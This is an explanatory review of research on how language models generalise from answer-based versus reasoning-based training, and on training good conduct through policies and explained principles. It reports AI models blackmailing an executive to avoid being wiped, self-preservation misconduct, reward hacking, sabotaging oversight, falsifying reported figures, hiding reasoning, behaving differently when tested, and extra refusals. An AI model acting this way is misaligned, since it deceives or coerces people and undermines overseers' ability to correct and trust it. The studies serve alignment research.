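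Rewarding correct answers helped in every test, but the model still failed on 85% of hands with the new card values. Some of what transferred may have been skill at correcting mistakes, because the model could read a checking program's feedback and try again. In a separate comparison on the card game, training with one check per problem improved the score under the new rule by 0.5 points, and training with ten improved it by 6.0.

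Answer rewards didn't work without some supervised training first, because the original model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. A little supervised training fixed the format, but with too much, the model overlearned the training rule and kept applying it, and answer rewards couldn't undo this.

### Varied rules and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of label supervision and traced it to the training prompts, which all stated the same rule. A model could therefore ignore the rule and still fit every training example.

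They confirmed this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The prompt told a label-trained model to write 1 for up, 2 for down and so on, but the program accepted only the words used in training. The model succeeded 93% of the time because it ignored the instruction and kept using those words.

The researchers then varied the rules during training and, separately, had models imitate reasoning traces. These are their results for a Llama model on the card game:

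| Training | Face cards count as 10 (as in training) | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Labels, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning traces, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Answer rewards, after a few steps of imitation | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varying the rules in training taught the label-trained model to read them, but it still failed when a rule introduced numbers above 10, which it had never seen. It had probably learned which small numbers combine to make 24 rather than how to search for a combination. The models that wrote out their reasoning could search, and they did well with the new numbers whether they had learned by imitation or from rewards.

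This is stronger evidence that written reasoning helps than that imitation works better than reinforcement learning. The reasoning traces came from another model that had been trained with rewards for its answers in the same game, and Lin and colleagues kept only the traces with right answers.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the amount of data also matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, such as science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning with answer rewards raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct response per question gave a lower score, but reinforcement learning had used eight responses per question. With eight responses per question, imitation transferred at least as well, even though about 98,000 of the roughly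 138,000 responses had wrong answers. Hou and colleagues think the larger sets helped because they included less common solution methods.

Some of this measured transfer comes from learning to give readable answers rather than from better reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2% and one of the imitation-trained models scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the imitation-trained model must usually have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. Answer rewards raised the MMLU-Pro score to 45.7%, and this increase alone accounts for three of the ten points gained on average.

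The strength of the original model also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on reasoning traces for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM model's AIME score rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn general habits from the game, such as backtracking, while weaker ones only learn to write more. Countdown involves no geometry or chemistry, so Qwen must have learned the subject matter before this training.

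Skills learned through reinforcement learning can transfer well to longer tasks but still reach a limit. In *MEM1* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on two questions at a time got an average of 1.87 right when given eight and 1.90 when given sixteen. A model trained by imitation got almost none right in either case.

### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Another way to test transfer is to change the details of a familiar problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also added clauses to some problems that had no effect on the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small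 kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning logically. The middle column supports this only weakly, because a score on 100 problems can easily be off by several points and the drops for the two strongest models are small.

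Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the experiment with 20 of the original 25 models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. For five of those eight, the change was not significant in any of four other prompt formats. The changed problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the extra mistakes may have been in arithmetic.

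Newer models do almost as well when a problem's names and numbers are changed. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cheap model, 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. The model got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the changed versions right.

The mistakes on problems with irrelevant clauses are harder to explain away, and Długosz and colleagues didn't retest those problems. Some of the mistakes may come from a reasonable expectation that every fact matters, since school problems rarely include one that doesn't. A pupil might also wonder whether to leave out the small kiwis. But this can't excuse every mistake. In another problem, o1-preview was given the current prices of some school supplies, told that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what the buyer should pay now. It took 10% off the current prices.

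Small models still have this weakness. In *DAGGER* (2026), models specialised in reasoning lost between 14 and 20 points when Bengali mathematics problems included distracting facts. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention inside a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that much more of it went to the distracting words when the model's answer was wrong. This is consistent with the distraction causing the mistakes, but a model that is already going wrong might also spread its attention over more of the text.

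### Apple's puzzles

Several of the same researchers at Apple then tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checkers Jumping: swap two groups of pieces by sliding and jumping.
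- River Crossing: ferry people across a river without leaving certain people together.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks.

The models solved small versions of the puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote shorter reasoning traces once the puzzles became too hard.

Critics replied that the experiment measured how much a model could write. A solution for n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the collapse came well before the models reached their output limits. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves into a 255-move solution.

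This answers the objection about space but leaves another, that a long solution gives more chances to slip. Suppose a model knows the method and carries out each move correctly with a fixed probability. Its chance of a perfect solution would be:

| Disks | Moves | 98% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 87% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 53% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.6% | 77% |
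| 10 | 1,023 | almost 0% | 36% |

A model that got each move right 98% of the time would make its first mistake after about 50 moves on average, and it would seem to collapse at about the same puzzle size as Apple's models did. The collapse therefore doesn't show that Apple's models lacked the method, although someone who relied on them to carry it out would still get wrong answers.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models of the same generation could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. This shows that they could state the general procedure. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have remembered it, and writing it doesn't require carrying out the procedure for thousands of moves.

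Slips can't explain the River Crossing results, where the models seldom made more than five valid moves. However, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of those puzzles had no solution. For instance, six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three people. Models were still marked wrong for failing to solve these puzzles. This invalidates the scores on the largest River Crossing puzzles but not the failures on smaller ones.

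Newer models do better on at least one of the puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro solves Blocks World problems by listing the blocks that are in the way and moving them in order. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas earlier models wrote less when the puzzles became too hard. This supports Bubeck's view that Apple's results describe obsolete models. However, the evidence that Gemini uses this procedure comes partly from summaries of its traces, which may not reflect how it reached its answers.

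What a model learns from solutions also depends on the puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small models on all four puzzles. The best model for Blocks World solved 75% of problems with ten blocks, which was more blocks than it had seen in training. On Tower of Hanoi, the models solved only the one-disk puzzle, which takes a single move. They solved no River Crossing problems, despite a low training loss.

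### Stating a concept and using it

A model can also explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. For example, it might explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then complete such a verse with a word that doesn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They found it was common across models and subjects.

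People rarely show this pattern, which is why exams can be short. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a teacher can choose a few questions that reveal all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call these keystone questions. Anyone who answers them all correctly must understand the concept, provided they misunderstand only in the ways people do. A language model may misunderstand in other ways, so its correct answers to the same questions are weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

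One likely reason for the difference is that people usually learn a definition along with examples of its use, and have trouble remembering one they can't apply. A model is trained on thousands of definitions and can learn to reproduce them separately from learning to apply them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers didn't match its actual method, possibly because it learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

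The argument's claim about humans has exceptions. Benny passed years of tests using rules that no teacher had anticipated, because the tests weren't good keystone questions even for him. Potemkin tests give good reason not to treat a correct explanation as proof of skill, but they compare finished models and don't show whether training on answers widens the gap between explanation and skill.

### Passing the test without doing the task

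A model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model has to write a program that decides whether a number is prime, and the reward depends on tests with 7, 9 and 11. A program that just stores the answers "yes", "no" and "yes" passes every test but fails on most other numbers.

The program is useless for new numbers, but the habit of writing such programs can transfer well. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have generally found that models trained to exploit tests in one kind of task also tend to do so in others, and sometimes behave worse in ways unrelated to tests. The effect varies in strength. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI compared a version of o3-mini that had learned to exploit coding tests with one that had not. The first sabotaged human oversight more often, but neither gave misaligned responses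 on the researchers' main set of questions.

Transfer alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the intended skill. Training rewards any answer that satisfies the checker, so a model can instead learn the general skill of finding what a checker measures and supplying it. Such a model would do well on any new problem with a similarly weak check. To tell the two skills apart, researchers have to test the model's work on cases the original check didn't cover, such as the number 15 in the example above.

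### Problems that only look familiar

The strongest models now handle severe changes to how a problem is presented. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, arranging the letters in a zigzag or alternating the words of two problems. The prompt explained how to recover the original, and the mathematics stayed the same.

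GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two open models lost about half of theirs. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the prompts. The open models' failures may reflect trouble with reading more than with mathematics, because the changes that split words into unfamiliar tokens lowered accuracy the most. Golikov and colleagues also counted responses that ran out of space as wrong.

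Unannounced changes can still lower accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to prompts, and GPT-5.4's accuracy in its reasoning mode fell by 14.7 points. The test used only 100 problems per condition, and a typing error in an important word can make the question itself unclear.

A more revealing test is a problem that looks familiar but needs a different approach. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested people and models on real riddles and on plain questions worded like riddles. Models did better on the real riddles because they gave clever answers even when the obvious one was right. People made the opposite mistake and did better on the plain questions. Expecting a trick is sensible, since most questions that sound like riddles are riddles, but the models did not check whether each question needed one.

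*BrainBench* (2026) found the same kind of error in everyday situations. If a car wash is just down the road, a model may suggest walking there, since walking is usually best for short distances. The model has learned that a car wash needs a car, but doesn't use that fact. Models averaged 40% on questions with a hidden physical requirement like this one.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested open models on unfamiliar visual puzzles and examined attempts that started from a wrong idea of how the puzzle worked. The models questioned the idea at least once in 89.4% of these attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. They often defended it by citing how such puzzles usually work, although nothing on the screen supported this.

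Current leading models can handle problems with new names and numbers, and usually problems in a strange format if they know how to read it. At least one can also use a general method to work through longer plans. They do less well when a problem resembles one they know but differs in a detail that changes the answer. Small open models still have trouble with irrelevant facts. Training on answers may contribute to these weaknesses, since a method that works on most problems of a familiar kind earns most of the reward. But these tests were run on finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of training on answers from that of pre-training.

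## Training good conduct by approved answers or by explained reasons

Developers also train models to behave well, for example to refuse to help with fraud but to explain how people can protect themselves from it. Here the "answer" is a response the developer approves, and the reasoning is why the developer approves it. A model could learn which responses earn approval without learning why, much as Skemp's pupil learned where to put the decimal point.

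Understanding the reasons behind answers matters more in conduct than in mathematics, where a program can usually check the model's answer against the right one. Most moral questions have no answer key, so people or judge models must decide what to reward. Anthropic notes that the training signal often becomes mixed when a developer's written principles conflict. Training examples also can't cover every situation. A model may have learned from ordinary conversations which requests to refuse, but those conversations don't settle what it should do if it is managing a company's email and discovers that the company plans to replace it.

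Researchers mostly test whether good conduct transfers to new situations. These tests don't show why a model behaved well. It may have understood the reasons, learned a broad habit, or suspected it was being tested.

### Teaching a model the policy

Before 2024, developers who had a written safety policy generally used it only to decide which responses to approve. The model saw the approved responses and had to infer the policy from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach a model the policy itself, in four steps:

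1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the policy into the prompt, and have the model write a reasoning trace and a response. A judge model that can read the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to imitate the traces and responses. It now has to recall the policy for itself.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with the same judge model scoring new responses.

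The third step supervises the reasoning and resembles STaR, in which Zelikman and colleagues deleted the hint after the model had used it. The fourth step judges only the outcome. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that the judge at this stage sees the prompt and the final response but not the reasoning trace. Penalising bad thoughts could teach the model to hide them, as later happened when Google accidentally penalised written reasoning.

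In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in a simple code how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing the payment. The model, o1, decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted such tricks much better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. But o1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasons before it answers, so comparing the two can't show how much the policy text contributed. OpenAI kept the training on policy reasoning for GPT-5 but changed the reward. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the new reward penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity and gives credit for any safe help.

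A plainly harmful request can't show whether a model has learned the reasons for refusing. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that one model refused such a request whether it had learned from bare refusals, from reasoning about safety rules, or from reasoning that also used example cases, and that only its explanations differed.

Learning to reason about a policy doesn't remove a model's earlier habits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones. The small models learned the pattern of reasoning but still gave some harmful responses, often after reasoning that discussed safety. The researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that, for many prompts whose first response was unsafe, more than half of the samples were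 safe.

To find out where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each model's internal activity at the end of a response with that of the same model before safety training:

similarity = (h₁ · h₀) / (‖h₁‖ × ‖h₀‖)

Here h₁ and h₀ are the lists of numbers that represent the response inside the trained and the original model, and the similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction. The similarity tended to be higher for unsafe responses, as if the model had reverted to its original behaviour. Choosing the least similar of eight responses reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, and by 22% to 48% in models that had also undergone reinforcement learning. All these models had learned from reasoning, so the results don't show whether training on bare refusals would have worked better or worse.

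### Good conduct with and without the reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the document that guides the training of its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants. The previous version was closer to a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company now wanted to teach the model why it should act in certain ways.

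Anthropic's researchers tested this idea on a known failure. In 2025, they had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads emails showing that a company executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In one typical response, the model called this "an ethical gray area" and acknowledged that it could be considered blackmail, but argued that the stakes were high.

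In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. For a second set, also showing only good behaviour, they added an instruction that made the AI discuss its ethical obligations, then deleted the instruction before training. In a third, much smaller set, the AI advised users who faced dilemmas instead of facing one itself.

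| Training examples | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| Reasoned advice to users | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

The figures are averages over three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because the conduct in their examples was equally good and only the discussion differed. The gap remained when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 transcripts. However, besides asking for reasons, the deleted instruction described the AI as deeply opposed to deception and willing to leave final decisions to humans. The third row may therefore partly reflect values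 that the AI stated more often, whether or not it explained them.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant section of the constitution. This could have changed what the AI recommended as well as the reasons it gave.

Training on dilemmas similar to the test also seems to have improved models' test results more than their general conduct. In a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did best overall, although its training set had only three million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas.

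Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The improvement may not have come from learning reasons, though. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests that it was partly continuing the scenario the way stories about AIs usually go. Stories about kind AIs could change how a model continues such scenarios without explaining anything, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any such stories might be enough to produce the improvement.

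### The same examples with different reasons

A cleaner test of whether reasons matter keeps the examples the same and changes only the explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using examples that expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheaper or because it is American.

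The researchers trained two copies of a Llama model on the same examples of cheese preferences, but first gave each copy a different set of documents explaining those preferences. One set explained them by affordability and the other by a fondness for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Since the examples were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. The documents alone had a weaker effect, so the models hadn't simply absorbed an opinion from them.

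Li and colleagues then applied the method to dilemmas in which an AI agent learns that it may be replaced. They wrote principles about self-preservation, explained the reasons for them in documents, and trained models on the documents and then on simple conversations. For comparison, they trained other models on conversations with reasoning traces, as in the imitation stage of deliberative alignment.

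| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the documents. They dealt directly with the fear of being shut down, the subject of the test, and added 41 million tokens of training text. The researchers also left out the deliberative method's reinforcement learning stage. When they increased the number of conversations to as many as 80,000, Qwen3-32B did almost as well with reasoning traces alone, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero.

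Li and colleagues also tested whether explanations work better than more detailed rules. Starting with five rules, they wrote one version that explained the values behind each rule and another, equally long, that divided each rule into many narrower ones. Both did better than the five rules alone. Explanations had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules. In Qwen3-32B, where the fault was already rare, the rate fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with narrower rules.

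### Rewarding good conduct without teaching reasons

Explaining the reasons may not be necessary if the examples are varied enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for good conduct without first teaching it any policy or principles. They wrote conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible risks, in twelve areas including medicine, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter within 50 minutes, and the model earns credit for avoiding a risky update to the whole fleet.

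These conversations made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines.

The good conduct also spread from one subject to others. When the researchers trained the model only on conversations about health, it improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these, which used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The improvement depended on what was rewarded, since a model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement.

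Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the conduct tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model had refused.

A model might also behave well because it suspects a test. This is a particular problem for research on covert misconduct, since a model that would hide its behaviour from users might also hide it from testers. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked separately at 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products, which are harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The smaller gain could mean that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or that ordinary use left less room for improvement.

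These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where examples of good conduct alone achieved little. One likely explanation is that Anthropic's examples all had a similar structure, while OpenAI's covered many subjects and traits. Kutasov and colleagues found that conduct improved faster when they varied the training prompts, even by listing tools that the model had no use for. The rewards also contained more information than simple approval. The marking scheme for the robots rewarded the model for stating the remaining risk plainly, which is part of an explanation. Comparing varied rewards with explained reasons in the same model would settle the matter, but neither group did this.

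### Whether models only recite the reasons

If a model can learn to give approved answers without understanding them, it can presumably learn to give approved reasons in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to pupils whose history teacher graded their "reflections" on their homework. The pupils wrote that they had sought out new primary sources and come to appreciate the complexity of history, when they had used Wikipedia and hated the homework.

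Models seem to produce moral language easily. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had a judge model sort their justifications into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of the models' responses but only about 20% of people's. The models' justifications hardly varied between dilemmas, and some models defended their choices with higher principles than the choices seemed to reflect.

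Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and blame alignment training, but the type of training had no statistically significant effect in their data. The mismatch between principles and choices is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people at any of Kohlberg's stages can defend either side of a dilemma. For that reason, Kohlberg scored people's reasons and not their choices.

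Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their own models were reciting the constitution. The models that remembered it best also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, so they weren't only memorising it. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This suggests that they had learned to report some of Claude's views without adopting them.

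A more direct test compares what a model judges to be right with what it does. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 248 scenarios for this purpose in *Principled Under Pressure*. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital will get a bonus, which pays for her job, if the figure is below 30. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently chose to report 38 minutes when asked what Dana should do. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

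OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios that tempted it most. Across all scenarios the effect was small, with pressure widening the gap between judgement and action by about two percentage points in OLMo-3 and three in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Telling OLMo-3 that it was in a safety evaluation didn't detectably change this effect. Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same original weights as Meta's model, showed no such effect. The later training must therefore matter, but the experiment can't show which part. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap may be larger in models that work independently.

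Reasoning before acting brought both affected models closer to their own judgement. But Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. In these, reasoning moved Llama-3.1 towards contacting the person who could give approval, which is arguably the best response. It still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule, which suggests that those two models were reasoning from the rule's text and not from its purpose. Developers might welcome this obedience, since a model that broke a rule whenever it disagreed would be hard to control.

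To tell whether a model acts on a reason or only recites it, researchers need situations in which the two lead to different conduct. Suppose a company tries to prevent fraud by requiring a manager's approval for payments, and a model has learned both the rule and the reason for it.

| Situation | A model that recites the reason | A model that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary payment | asks for approval and mentions fraud | asks for approval and mentions fraud |
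| A suspicious refund, which the rule doesn't cover | issues the refund | asks for approval |
| A copy of the model that learned the same rule as a way to limit spending | gives the new reason but still issues the suspicious refund if it is small | gives the new reason and watches the total spent, including on refunds |

Most safety tests contain cases like the first row. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment is closest to the third, and its result suggests that models act on reasons, at least for simple preferences, but we can't safely assume the same for moral principles. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each changed the model's adherence to the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely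 predicted the effect (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted it much better (0.45). A model's behaviour after learning a value therefore depends much more on how the model applies that value than on how people describe it.
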